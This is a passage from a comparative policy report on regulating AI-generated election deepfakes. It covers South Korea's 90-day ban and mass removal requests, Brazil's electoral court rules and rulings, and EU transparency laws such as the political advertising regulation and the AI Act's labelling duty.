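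The penalty may also shrink as AI becomes familiar. Tuquero cites a November 2025 study by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, in which campaigns said they were wary of generative AI because they feared a bad reaction from the media and the public. Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst at the center, thinks President Trump's regular use of AI imagery has made it seem normal. If voters stop minding AI, honest campaigns will find it easier to disclose, but the label will also do less to discourage people from making deepfakes.

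## South Korea: a pre-election deepfake ban with mass removal

South Korean legislators first considered requiring labels on AI-generated campaign content, the rule most American states chose, but they passed one of the broadest bans anywhere. The commission that enforces the ban searches for violations itself, while South Australia's waits for complaints. During the 2025 presidential campaign, the Korean commission sent 10,510 requests to delete AI-generated posts.

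### How a labelling rule became a ban

During the 2022 presidential campaign, the conservative People Power Party ran a popular series of videos in which an AI avatar of its candidate, Yoon Suk Yeol, cheekily answered questions. The National Election Commission allowed the videos. Its guidance for that year's elections let campaigners use deepfakes if they labelled them and avoided falsehoods and defamation, according to the legal news site 한국법률일보.

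Yoon won, and by June some of the party's candidates for local office were using his avatar in fake videos of him endorsing them. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026) reports that the commission could do little, because the election law had no penalty for such videos.

A committee of the National Assembly began discussing the problem in November 2023. It at first leaned towards allowing AI with a label, and members discussed whether AI could make campaigns cheaper. Then Jang Dong-hyeok, who now leads the People Power Party, argued that the law could not easily define fake videos and that the potential for abuse was great. The committee settled on a complete ban near elections and labels at other times. The Assembly passed the law on 20 December 2023, and The Korea Times (2024) reports that it took effect on 29 January, ten weeks before a general election.

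### What Article 82-8 forbids

From 90 days before an election until election day, Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act bans making, editing, distributing, screening or posting AI-generated sounds, images or videos for campaigning if they are "difficult to distinguish from reality". Violators face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won, roughly $7,000 to $35,000. Before the 90 days begin, campaigners may use such material if they label it, but they must delete it from the internet by the time the ban starts.

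The Act calls all of this deepfake material, even when it shows no real person, and the official figures use the word in the same broad sense. Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering* describes a May 2025 complaint that included ten YouTube videos in which AI-generated newsreaders promoted or attacked candidates. The complaint also covered 35 posts of images showing candidates in prison uniform.

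The National Election Commission's casebook for campaigners, *정치관계법 사례예시집* (2026), explains that the ban in Article 82-8 does not cover text, even in a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. Nor does it cover pictures edited by hand in ordinary photo-editing software, though it can apply if the editor used the software's AI features. A forger can therefore avoid the ban by editing pictures by hand. Canada's new offence does not have this gap because it does not mention AI.

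When officials decide whether a fake is hard to distinguish from reality, they disregard any label on it and whether a viewer could spot the fake by studying it closely or knowing about deepfakes. A cartoon character that speaks with a candidate's real voice can break the rule if people might mistake the situation for a real one.

The ban's main limit is that it covers only campaigning, which means trying to get a particular candidate elected or defeated. Simply expressing an opinion about an election doesn't count. Legislators may use AI-generated videos to report on their work when the law otherwise allows such reports, but a supporter who makes one on a legislator's behalf is campaigning and breaks the ban.

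### The older offence of spreading false information

Article 250 of the same Act punishes people who publish false facts to get a candidate elected or defeated, whatever technology they use. In a case about a presidential candidate's remarks, South Korea's Supreme Court (2025) held that courts should judge such a statement by the overall impression it gives an ordinary voter. This test should make the offence easier to apply to invented footage, which may state nothing in words.

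A label doesn't protect someone who publishes a false claim. A campaigner who posts an unlabelled fake before the 90-day period faces a heavier penalty if it also breaks Article 250.

In February 2026 Park Seong-jin, who was seeking the Democratic Party's nomination for mayor of a district in Ulsan, posted a fake news report saying that TIME magazine had chosen him to lead the district. AI had generated the newsreader's face and voice. The 90-day ban didn't start until 5 March, but the commission filed a complaint against him on 9 February for spreading false information with a deepfake, and Park withdrew two weeks later. Korea JoongAng Daily calls this the first such report to police, but the May 2025 complaint came earlier, so the description is accurate only if it means the first for a false claim.

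Article 82-8 is much easier to enforce because officials don't have to establish what is true. Suppose a candidate appears to confess to taking a bribe in an AI-generated recording. Under Article 250, a court may have to decide whether she took the money or spoke the words. To apply Article 82-8, officials only have to show that AI produced a realistic recording and that someone posted it to damage her campaign.

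### From a suspicious post to a removal request

Kim Myung-hoon, a reporter for 한국법률일보, described the commission's procedure before the June 2025 presidential election. From 9 April, special teams at the national and provincial commissions continuously monitored online posts. Staff watched and listened for signs of AI in suspicious videos, then ran them through detection software and had an AI expert examine them. If the team suspected a violation, it asked the social network or web portal to delete the post. The commission said it would file criminal complaints over malicious fakes with a wide reach.

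For the June 2026 local elections, the commission had a 440-person team, set up in December 2025, that also handled defamation and other false information. It used a detector called Aegis, developed by the National Forensic Service and the Korea Electronics Technology Institute. A commission official told Korea JoongAng Daily that staff increasingly depended on the software because they couldn't tell many of the videos from real footage by eye. The detector's mistakes therefore matter more under this law than under a ban on false statements, because the offence depends on whether the content was made with AI.

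The official also said the commission struggles to find content in closed group chats on messaging apps such as KakaoTalk. The commission can search for violations without waiting for a complaint, but searching doesn't help with messages that neither officials nor rivals can see.

As under the Victorian committee's proposal in Australia, a platform acts only after officials have reviewed a post, so it doesn't have to decide itself which posts are fake. But unlike South Australia's slower procedure, the three-step check gives the person who posted the video no chance to reply.

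### Three elections in figures

The commission made 388 removal requests during the April 2024 general election, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*, or 387, according to Asia Business Daily's *Eradicating Deepfake in Presidential Election... National Election Commission Deploys Large-scale Surveillance Personnel*. A year later, the number was 27 times higher. In 2026, the commission had nearly reached the 2025 total with a week to go before the election, according to Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*.

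| | General election, April 2024 | Presidential election, June 2025 | Local elections, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Removal requests** | 388 | 10,510 | 10,319 by 27 May |
| **Commission warnings** | No public figure | No public figure | 32 by 20 May |
| **Commission complaints and requests for investigation** | No public figure | At least one complaint, against three people | 3 by 20 May |
| **People investigated by police** | No public figure | 26 | 87 |
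| **People police referred to prosecutors** | No public figure | 3 | 26 |

The commission doesn't appear to have explained the jump between 2024 and 2025. Some of the increase was surely real, because AI tools had become better and easier to use. Asia News Network's *Deepfakes cast shadow over South Korea’s presidential election* reports that by then anyone could make a realistic campaign-style deepfake in under two minutes. But the commission was also searching harder, with a large new team.

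Officials may also have changed what they counted. Korea JoongAng Daily describes the 2024 total as a count of videos, while reports on 2026 refer to posts. If the commission counted each fake once in 2024 but counted every copy in later years, the totals aren't comparable. The counting methods for 2025 and 2026 were probably more similar, but the 2025 election was for a single office and the 2026 election was for thousands of local ones.

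### Can a commission keep up?

The 2026 ban began on 5 March, so the 10,319 requests up to 27 May average at most about 123 a day. For a team of 440, that is one request per person every three and a half days. In the final week the rate rose to about 212 a day, still less than one for every two people.

These ratios understate the work, because the team had other duties and must have checked many lawful posts for each illegal one it found. The ratios still show that an election commission with enough staff can process thousands of AI-generated posts. South Australia's entire commission has 30 staff, although South Korea has more than 25 times as many people as the state.

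The law's design probably helps as much as the number of staff. A South Korean official only has to decide whether a post is realistic, AI-generated and meant to influence votes, and then send a removal request, without judging whether a claim is true or drafting a retraction. Even with 440 investigators, South Australia could not get through 10,000 cases if one commissioner still had to rule on each claim.

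A quick removal request achieves nothing if the platform ignores it, and there appear to be no published figures for how long removal takes. Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight* has the closest substitute, data that the commission gave to Jung Heeyong, a People Power Party legislator. Officials detected 251,379 illegal election posts of all kinds over four elections from 2022 to 2025, and 11,105 were still online despite deletion requests. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube were among the slowest to act.

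About 96 per cent of the posts had therefore gone, which is a good result, but the figure does not show whether they disappeared within an hour or only after the election. Early voting in 2026 took place on 29 and 30 May, so a removal delayed by even a few days could have come too late for many voters. For the 2026 campaign, the Korea Communications Commission, the media regulator, planned a joint body with platform companies to speed up deletions.

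### Many removals, few penalties

By 20 May 2026 the commission had requested the removal of 8,832 posts. It had also issued 32 warnings, filed two criminal complaints and asked for one investigation, or about one such action for every 250 posts.

The police figures are more complete because the six-month time limit for prosecuting most election offences expired on 3 December. Choi (2026), in *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가*, reports that police investigated 87 people over deepfake campaigning in the local elections and referred 26 to prosecutors. The 87 made up about 1 per cent of the 8,192 people police investigated for all election offences.

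One person can publish many posts, so these figures don't show that 99 per cent of offenders escaped. The three people in the May 2025 complaint were accused of publishing at least 45 posts between them. At that rate, about 700 people would have published all 10,510 posts that year. Police investigated only 26 people, and the real number who posted was likely higher than 700 because those three were probably unusually active.

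The number of people under investigation more than tripled in 2026, although removal requests seem to have stayed about the same. That suggests tougher enforcement, but police were also investigating twice as many people for election offences overall as at the previous local elections. It was the first election in which police had sole responsibility for such investigations.

Fines for breaking the labelling rule may be easier to impose. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) reported in December that a local branch of the commission had fined two people in North Gyeongsang Province 5 million won (about $3,400) each. This is half the minimum fine for breaking the 90-day ban, and the next nationwide election was more than five months away, so the two were probably punished for missing labels. A fine that a local office can impose is a more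 believable threat to an ordinary user than a seven-year sentence that hardly anyone expects.

There is little sign so far that the ban has discouraged people from making election deepfakes. It might have kept the number lower than it would otherwise have been, but the removal figures can't show that because the tools for making deepfakes improve every year.

### Supporters who mean no harm

On 13 May 2026, a picture appeared online of a man in a Rebuilding Korea Party jacket, seen from behind, carrying shopping bags through a traditional market. He looked like Cho Kuk, who was standing for parliament in a by-election. The picture turned out to be AI-generated, and Cho's campaign denied making it, but thousands of people had already seen it.

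If the picture was meant to help Cho, it broke the ban, even though at worst it could have made voters believe that he had been shopping. The commission says people often ask why it interferes with posts they made just as fans. Some politicians say that it is unrealistic to police everything supporters create, and that AI can make campaigning much cheaper.

In April 2025 the commission had warned voters that posting an AI-generated voice or image of a favoured candidate with a message of support was an offence, just as an attack was. The general reason it gave was that false information and defamation can irreparably damage a candidate and distort the result. That is a good reason to act quickly against the fake prison photographs, but a weak one for deleting a post showing a man with his shopping.

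In practice, the commission seems to delete harmless posts and file complaints only about malicious ones. This spares most fans a criminal record, but they still depend on officials' restraint because the offence covers both kinds of post. There appears to be no public breakdown of how many of the roughly 10,000 removed posts were flattering, satirical or false, so nobody outside the commission can tell how much harmless speech is removed.

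### The constitutional complaint

Open Net Korea's *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025) explains the digital rights group's challenge to the ban, filed with the Constitutional Court on 1 October 2025. The group objects that Article 82-8 can punish satire, reconstructions of real events and even a picture edited to show better weather. It could also punish people who campaign using an invented face because they fear retaliation. The ban applies even when the content is labelled or made with consent.

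The group calls the law unprecedented worldwide, which is only a slight exaggeration. South Australia's ban also has no exception for satire, but it covers only simulations of real people, allows them with the person's consent, and carries small fines.

The ban covers only posts made for campaigning, which gives satirists some protection because a joke about a politician isn't always an attempt to defeat them. But in the ninety days before a vote, a video mocking a candidate can easily look like such an attempt. The casebook's section on the ban lists no exemption for satire.

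Open Net Korea also argues that the ban is unnecessary, noting that the commission had said before the ban that it could act against false deepfakes under Article 250. The Constitutional Court has held in earlier election cases that restrictions on political speech must be the minimum needed. South Korea accepts labels until the 90th day before an election, so the government will have to explain why labels are not enough from that day on.

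One argument for the ban is that a false claim can spread too far to correct in the last weeks of a campaign, and the American experiments suggest that labels do little to stop people sharing fakes. This would justify banning deceptive depictions of candidates, but it hardly explains why a candidate can't approve a harmless video of herself. No ruling on the complaint appears to be public as of early December 2026.

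### Removal first, judges later

The commission requests removals without going to a judge. The person affected can challenge a request in court, but the election may be over by the time the court rules.

Two days before the April 2020 general election, the election commission in Daejeon asked the operator of an online community for women to delete three posts. It said that they broke a rule against demeaning people by sex or region while campaigning. The operator sued and lost in the appeal court in 2023. On 11 December 2025, more than five and a half years after the request, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled in *2023두39601 정보 삭제 요청 처분 취소* (2025) that none of the posts broke the rule, and sent the case back to the appeal court.

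The case involved the same power to request deletion and the same test of what counts as campaigning, though it did not concern deepfakes. Two of the three posts did not count as campaigning under that test. One criticised news coverage of two female candidates' criminal records, and the other condemned a man who had thrown a stone at a party member helping a candidate campaign. Officials misjudged both, so they have probably made similar mistakes with some of the thousands of AI-generated posts.

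Requiring a judge to approve 200 requests a day would slow removals badly. An independent panel that reviewed disputed removals within a day or two could restore lawful posts while people were still voting, without delaying other removals.

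## Brazil: an electoral court that orders platforms to act

Brazil involves judges from the start, whereas in South Korea election officials request removals and judges review them later, if at all. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, or TSE) runs national elections, writes the detailed campaign rules and judges disputes about them. The law requires it to issue the rules by 5 March of each election year. It first regulated AI in February 2024 because Congress had failed to act, according to MundoCoop.

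The TSE has seven justices, three of whom also sit on the Supreme Federal Court, the country's highest. It handles disputes about presidential campaigns itself and leaves most others to regional courts and local judges.

### The 2024 rules

The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024) requires campaign material made with AI to carry a prominent notice that names the technology. Audio needs the notice at the beginning, and still images need a watermark. Routine quality improvements, logos and the usual montages of candidates with their supporters are exempt.

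The resolution bans synthetic audio or video that creates or alters the image or voice of a person, even a dead or fictitious one, to help or harm a candidate. The ban applies even if the content is labelled or the person consented. But it doesn't cover still images, so a fake photograph is illegal only if it lacks a label or breaks another rule, such as the ban on fabricated content that spreads notoriously false facts.

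On paper, a candidate who breaks either ban can lose their registration or, once elected, their office. Britain also removes winners for lying, but only about a candidate's personal character or conduct.

Platforms must act immediately, without waiting for a judge, if they detect notoriously false content that could harm the integrity of the election or if a user reports it. They share liability if they leave up certain material during the election period, including unlabelled AI content. If someone paid to promote a falsehood, the court can order the platform to promote a correction free of charge, with the same reach. South Australian parties have posted retractions late at night and buried them, which this rule would make much harder.

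### What changed for 2026

The electoral court, the TSE, unanimously toughened the rules in March 2026, before that October's general election, with *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026). In *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026), who work for three civil-society groups, saw both important advances and problems in the changes.

| | 2024 rule | Added in 2026 |
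|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Labels and the deepfake ban apply during and before the campaign | No new AI content depicting candidates or public figures, even with a label, from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it |
| **Copies** | Lower judges must follow TSE rulings on similar false claims about the voting process | Platforms that know of a removal order must remove copies without a new order |
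| **Proof** | No special rule for AI content | A judge may make the publisher prove that the content is lawful |
| **Chatbots** | Campaign chatbots may not pretend to be the candidate | AI services may not recommend or rank candidates, even if a user asks |

The 72-hour rule is a sensible way to deal with fakes posted late in a campaign. A platform only has to decide whether a new video of a candidate is AI-generated and when it was posted, not whether it is deceptive. But the rule also stops a candidate from publishing a harmless, labelled AI-generated video of herself during that period.

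The rule on proof is riskier because a politician could exploit it to suppress damaging but real evidence. When proving manipulation would be too burdensome for the complainant, a judge can require the publisher to show how and at what stages they used AI, and that the information is true. Someone who made a video can do this, but someone who received an authentic leaked recording may not be able to.

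### A removal order over a fake football match

On 13 June 2026, Lindbergh Farias, a federal deputy allied with President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, posted a realistic video of an invented football match on Instagram. In it, Lula's team beat a team of his political opponents, including Flávio Bolsonaro, a senator about to run for president. The caption linked Bolsonaro's side to militias and organised crime. Bolsonaro's Liberal Party petitioned the TSE, reporting that the video already had 30,600 views.

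Justice André Mendonça granted part of the request before hearing the full case, according to the TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026). The party had to show that its complaint was plausible and that delay would cause harm. Mendonça accepted that satire and football metaphors are ordinary political speech. But he thought some viewers could mistake these images for real ones, and he saw no clear notice that they were made with AI.

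He ordered the post removed within 24 hours, with a daily fine of an unspecified amount for noncompliance. He also sent the order to Instagram, which had to remove the post within 24 hours and report back to the court. Farias could repost the video only with a proper label. The full court unanimously endorsed the order on 14 August, two months after the video appeared.

Mendonça also distinguished criticism from factual accusations, much as South Australia does. Calling a candidate tolerant of organised crime may be criticism, but saying that he took money from a criminal organisation is a factual claim that needs some basis.

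The judgment doesn't record when the video came down. A later case against Facebook's Brazilian company, the TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), shows that compliance can be poor. A coalition accused the company of restricting the reach of its posts and neglecting duties, including labelling AI content. The court issued 17 orders, backed by a daily fine, that applied until the end of the October runoff. After the runoff, Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze found that the company had complied only partly and late. He held that the case could continue, so the company could still face a financial penalty, though too late to help voters.

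### Copies of content already judged unlawful

The Liberal Party had also asked for hash-blocking, in which a platform computes a digital fingerprint of a file and automatically blocks uploads that match it. Mendonça refused for the time being because he feared that broad blocking would also block legitimate criticism, journalism and debate about the case. The party could later submit the addresses of specific copies, or evidence that people were coordinating to spread the video.

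The 2026 resolution seems to demand more than Mendonça did. Once a platform knows of a removal order, it must immediately remove identical or "substantially equivalent" posts that reproduce the content in whole or in part, or it shares liability. Instagram received the full decision, so it was arguably responsible for the copies that Mendonça had declined to make it block.

The rule lets one decision cover many versions of an advertisement, but somebody still has to decide which versions are equivalent. Adding a clear label would bring a copy of the football video into compliance with Mendonça's order. A news report about the case might include the same footage.

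The 2024 resolution also created a public repository of TSE decisions on false claims about the voting system, the electoral process or the electoral courts. Lower judges must consult it and follow the full court's rulings on substantially similar content, and they can give platforms less than 24 hours to comply. The repository includes decisions in which the court refused to order content removed, so it can also help protect lawful posts.

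### Two rulings on what counts as a deepfake

During the 2024 municipal elections, Evandro Leitão, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza, posted a TikTok video in which AI-altered versions of Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo endorsed him. A local judge fined him 15,000 reais, roughly $3,000. The regional court cancelled the fine because it didn't think the video could help or harm a candidacy.

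The TSE restored the fine and unanimously confirmed that decision in *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026). Leitão had argued that the video was a crude joke and that regional courts had settled on requiring a deepfake to look authentic. The TSE answered that the ban was "objective", so nobody had to prove that the video could mislead voters. The ruling came in May 2026, 19 months after the election.

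Less than four months later, the court changed its approach. At the July convention that nominated Flávio Bolsonaro, the Liberal Party had shown an AI-generated version of his father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, endorsing him. A federation that includes Lula's Workers' Party complained, but the court rejected its urgent request by four votes to three on 1 September, according to Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026).

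The court held that AI content is a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to pass for a real recording. It also voted five to two to limit the ban to election propaganda, and the majority didn't think the convention video qualified. The three dissenters replied that even if the video was lawful at the convention, it became unlawful when the party streamed it live on social media, as Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha, mas não vê ilícito* (2026) reports.

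The new test is better for satire because it excludes caricatures and stylised avatars. But the court had overruled Fortaleza's regional judges for taking much the same view. Six of the seven justices who decided the September case had joined the May ruling.

The change also came late. In mid-August, seven weeks before the first round of voting, Fuzeira (2026) reported in *O que esperar do veredicto do TSE sobre o uso de deepfakes* that the justices still disagreed about the scope of the ban and the penalties. The September decision could have affected more than 50 pending cases, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026). These included cases about fake endorsements and invented opinion polls.

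The judgment leaves unclear whether a label can make such a video legal. Mendonça allowed Farias to repost his realistic video with a label. Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques agreed with the removal but thought the video also broke the deepfake ban, a violation that a label can't fix.

### The Supreme Federal Court's ruling on platforms

Under Article 19 of Brazil's 2014 internet law, a platform was generally liable for a user's post only if it had disobeyed a court order to remove it. In 2024 the TSE required platforms to remove some content without an order, which was hard to reconcile with Article 19.

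In June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court held Article 19 partly unconstitutional. A platform can now be liable for many kinds of illegal content if it ignores a notice from a user, and it is presumed liable for illegal paid advertisements. Defamation claims still generally need a court order, but once a court has found a post defamatory, platforms must remove identical copies when notified. The ruling left the TSE's election rules in place, so stricter duties still apply in campaigns than in ordinary disputes.

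Itabira Online reports that on 17 June 2026 the justices unanimously settled the final wording and confirmed the main result. That result is almost the opposite of the American position, where Section 230 stopped California from imposing removal duties.

The ruling gives platforms a stronger reason to act on complaints, including unfounded ones, such as a rival campaign's report of a harsh but lawful video. A platform risks paying damages if it wrongly leaves a video up, but it usually risks much less by wrongly taking one down.

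### How large the caseload became

Brazil's electoral courts had received more than 9,500 cases about disinformation and digital campaigning by the day before the first round in October 2026, up from 3,400 in the same period of 2022 (Spagnuolo, *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026*, 2026). By 22 October, the TSE alone had a record 804 actions (Meio News, *TSE bate recorde e contabiliza mais de 800 ações na reta final*, 2026).

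Most of these cases probably didn't involve deepfakes. Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (2026) reports that researchers at the Brazilian institute IDP and the legal database Jusbrasil found 403 electoral court decisions on deepfakes since 2020, and that the number rose by 356 per cent in 2026. Better tools must explain some of that increase, but candidates and lawyers also had clearer rules to invoke than in earlier years.

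The supply of fakes was also growing. Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) describes a study by the fact-checking organisation Observatório Lupa that found a 308 per cent increase in one year. This is a rough guide to the trend, because fact-checkers can record only the fakes they find.

Brazil can handle thousands of cases because it spreads them among judges across the country, whereas South Australia relies on one commissioner. But the number of cases is a poor measure of speed, and there appears to be no public national figure for how many removal orders were issued or how long platforms took to obey them.

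The campaign rules don't apply to messages that individuals send consensually in private or in restricted groups. Like the ACT's exemption for private sharing, this exemption leaves room for fakes to spread. Meio News named campaigns' use of WhatsApp channels as one of the court's main challenges in the runoff.

### The dispute over the court's power

The TSE writes the rules, interprets them and punishes those who break them. It can change its interpretation in the middle of a campaign, as it did in September. A party can sometimes appeal a ruling to the Supreme Federal Court, but three of that court's members sit on the TSE.

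The court defends the rules partly by saying that the law requires it to issue them. In his opinion on the 2026 resolution, Justice Kassio Nunes Marques cited this statutory duty, denied that the rules were a package of threats and punishments, and noted that the public had submitted 326 suggestions. According to Coutinho (2026), in *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético*, Azevedo Marques argued, more practically, that courts need preventive tools because generative AI has made their work harder.

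These are good reasons to have rules, but they don't explain why the same judges should both write and apply them. Congress could reduce the problem by passing its own law on AI in campaigns.

Inconsistent rulings are a more immediate problem, in Fortaleza and elsewhere. IDP's *Construindo Consensos* examined regional courts' deepfake decisions from 2024. Central to its analysis is the "electoral indifferent", meaning content with too little connection to an election for electoral judges to intervene. Judges can easily disagree about whether a joke has enough of a connection.

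Accusations of political bias are harder to assess. The TSE barred Jair Bolsonaro from running for office in 2023, and his supporters have long accused it of favouring the left. In 2026 the left also had grounds for suspicion. Within three weeks, the court endorsed the removal of a video by one of Lula's allies and refused to act against a video that helped Flávio Bolsonaro. Jair Bolsonaro had appointed two of the four justices in the September majority, Nunes Marques and Mendonça, to the Supreme Federal Court.

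But Lula appointed a third member of that majority, Dias Toffoli, and all seven justices agreed about the football video. The two cases also raised different legal questions. Testing for bias would require comparing the court's rulings on similar complaints from each side across hundreds of cases, and no such study appears to be public.

The harshest penalty has also been less prominent in practice than in the rules. The TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026) reports that Toffoli, at a seminar in the Dominican Republic, emphasised how strict Brazil's rules on AI in campaigns are. A second 2026 resolution (TSE, 2026) treats unlawful AI content as misuse of the media and, in some circumstances, abuse of power. Yet Leitão received only a fine, as did the campaign in another 2024 case the court cited, which involved a fake endorsement from Donald Trump.

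### Evidence of over-removal

The evidence that platforms removed too little in 2026 is better than the evidence that they removed too much. *Plataformas mantêm anúncios e recomendações políticas irregulares no dia da votação* (Melo, 2026) describes monitoring that found irregular political advertisements still online on the day of the first round. Some were scams that impersonated the TSE and told people they could vote over the internet. Such falsehoods are among the easiest to judge, and platforms had been paid to run the advertisements.

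This doesn't rule out over-removal, because a platform can miss scams and also delete lawful jokes. The court may have gone too far with the football video. Mendonça acknowledged its playful tone, and ordering Farias to add a label within 24 hours would have left his criticism online. But Mendonça let him repost it and refused to order automatic blocking, which posed the greater danger to other people's speech.

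Removals that platforms make on their own initiative are much harder to study because they never appear in the repository of TSE decisions. For some of these removals, the 2026 resolution requires platforms to explain the removal to the user and allow an appeal, and users can also ask a judge to restore a post. These safeguards are useful, but a user who wins after the vote has still lost the chance to reach voters before it. The resolution also requires platforms to submit compliance plans with measurable indicators. If the court required those indicators to include wrongful removals and the time taken to reverse them, researchers could start to estimate how much lawful speech the system suppresses.

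## The European Union: transparency duties for political advertisements, platforms and AI content

European Union law mostly governs who pays for a political advertisement, which voters it targets and whether AI-generated content carries a label. The EU has no general ban on false election claims and no equivalent of Brazil's electoral judges, who decide whether a campaign video may stay online. Each member state decides which campaign lies to punish. France gives a judge 48 hours to rule on some false claims, while Denmark is planning a law against realistic deepfakes shared without the depicted person's consent, according to the Ukrainian news site Internetua.

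In October 2026, five weeks before a general election, Spain's conservative People's Party (PP) published deepfakes of people linked to the governing Socialists, creating a difficult case for the EU's approach.

### Who paid, and who was targeted

Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers messages from political actors and any other message "liable and designed to influence" an election, voting behaviour or legislation. Normally someone must have paid for the message, produced it in-house or made it part of a campaign. The definition excludes ordinary journalism and opinions people express in a personal capacity.

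Suppose a party pays a news website to run an advertisement about pensions. The party must declare that it is political. The website must label it, name the sponsor and the election, and disclose any targeting. It must also link to a longer notice that shows how much the party paid and where the money came from. The largest platforms must keep this information in their own public archives, and other online publishers must send it to a European archive. The records stay public for seven years.

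The rules on targeting are stricter. An online advertiser may use personal data to choose its audience only if it collected the data from the people concerned and they separately agreed to its use for political advertising. It may not profile them by sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity or political opinion. With a few exceptions, companies may not sell advertising about an election to sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before the vote. Fines can reach 6 per cent of a company's annual worldwide turnover.

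These duties do not require advertisements to be true. An advertisement can contain a lie about how a mayor voted on a library and still comply with the regulation, as long as its notice is complete. However, the mayor can learn from the notice whom to sue, and she can use the archive to find versions meant for other voters.

Organic posts mostly fall outside the transparency duties. The definition of political advertising is broad enough to cover a video that a party makes in-house and posts on its own account. But most of the duties apply to companies that provide advertising services, and a platform that hosts a post for free isn't providing such a service.

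### Google and Meta stop selling political advertisements

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU before the regulation applied. Meta announced the same in July 2025, and both had stopped by the October deadline.

Google objected that the definition could cover advertisements on a very wide range of issues, and that no reliable data covered all local and regional elections in the EU. It also expected the official guidance to arrive too late. Meta called the requirements unworkable and complained about the limits on targeting. The Commission says, correctly, that the regulation does not ban political advertising, and it published guidelines to help companies comply.

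Google was right to complain about the guidance, which the Commission issued only days before the rules took effect. Its complaint about the definition is also partly justified. Google's own European rules had covered little beyond advertisements featuring parties, candidates or referendums, so a charity's advertisement about a climate bill would have been a new problem. That argument is weaker for Meta, which had required disclosure on social issues for years. The rule on separate consent probably mattered more to Meta, since few users would agree to political targeting if asked directly.

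A platform that bans political advertisements still has to recognise them, and Meta's record on this is poor. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat et al., 2022) examined 33.8 million advertisements. Among those that sponsors had not declared as political, Facebook missed 61 per cent more political advertisements worldwide than it detected. The audit predates the ban, and Meta's detection may have improved. But if Meta still misses a similar share, those advertisements run without the sponsor's name, which is worse for voters than the old system.

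A ban on political advertisements can also shift spending to undisclosed paid promotion. TikTok already refused political advertisements when Romania voted for a president in November 2024, but declassified intelligence documents alleged that paid influencers had promoted the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu on the platform without disclosing that they were paid. The Constitutional Court annulled the first round, which he had won.

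There is little good evidence on what replaced paid advertising after October 2025. Researchers would have to compare organic posts before and after the ban, and count undeclared payments to influencers. The ban probably helps parties and politicians who already have large followings, because new candidates can no longer buy some attention cheaply on the EU's most popular platforms.

### A label on deepfakes, even satirical ones

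Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, works like an American disclosure law but applies all year and to every subject. Anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake has to disclose that the content is artificial, unless they made it as a personal, non-professional activity. The duty clearly covers a political party but may not cover a supporter who makes deepfakes in their spare time.

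The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or altered content that resembles real people, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The disclosure must be clear and distinguishable, and it must appear no later than the viewer's first exposure to the content. A notice that appears 20 seconds into a video, as in Ken Paxton's Genesis advertisement in Texas, would probably come too late.

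The maker of a deepfake in an "evidently" satirical, artistic or fictional work still has to disclose it, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. This seems a sensible answer to Judge Mendez's objection to California's labels on satire, but it leaves the difficult question of how faint a notice can be and still disclose anything.

Another part of Article 50 requires companies that build generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can read. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the duty to disclose deepfakes, but it gave companies whose systems were already on the market before August 2026 four extra months to add the marks.

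| Law | Main duty for campaigns or platforms | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulation 2024/900** | Notices, archives and limits on targeting for political advertising | In full effect since 10 October 2025 |
| **AI Act, users of AI systems** | Disclose deepfakes | In effect since 2 August 2026 |
| **AI Act, makers of AI systems** | Mark output so that software can recognise it | In effect since 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for older ones |
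| **Digital Services Act** | The largest platforms must assess and reduce risks to elections | In effect since 2023 |

National authorities enforce the disclosure duty, and fines can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. That is far more than the $10,000 a company risks in South Australia. But the duty was less than three months old when the Spanish video appeared. The experiments on American voters also suggest that a bare AI label does little to stop people sharing a fake.

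### Risk duties for the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they must assess the risks their services create, including harm to "civic discourse and electoral processes", and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Act lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible step. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

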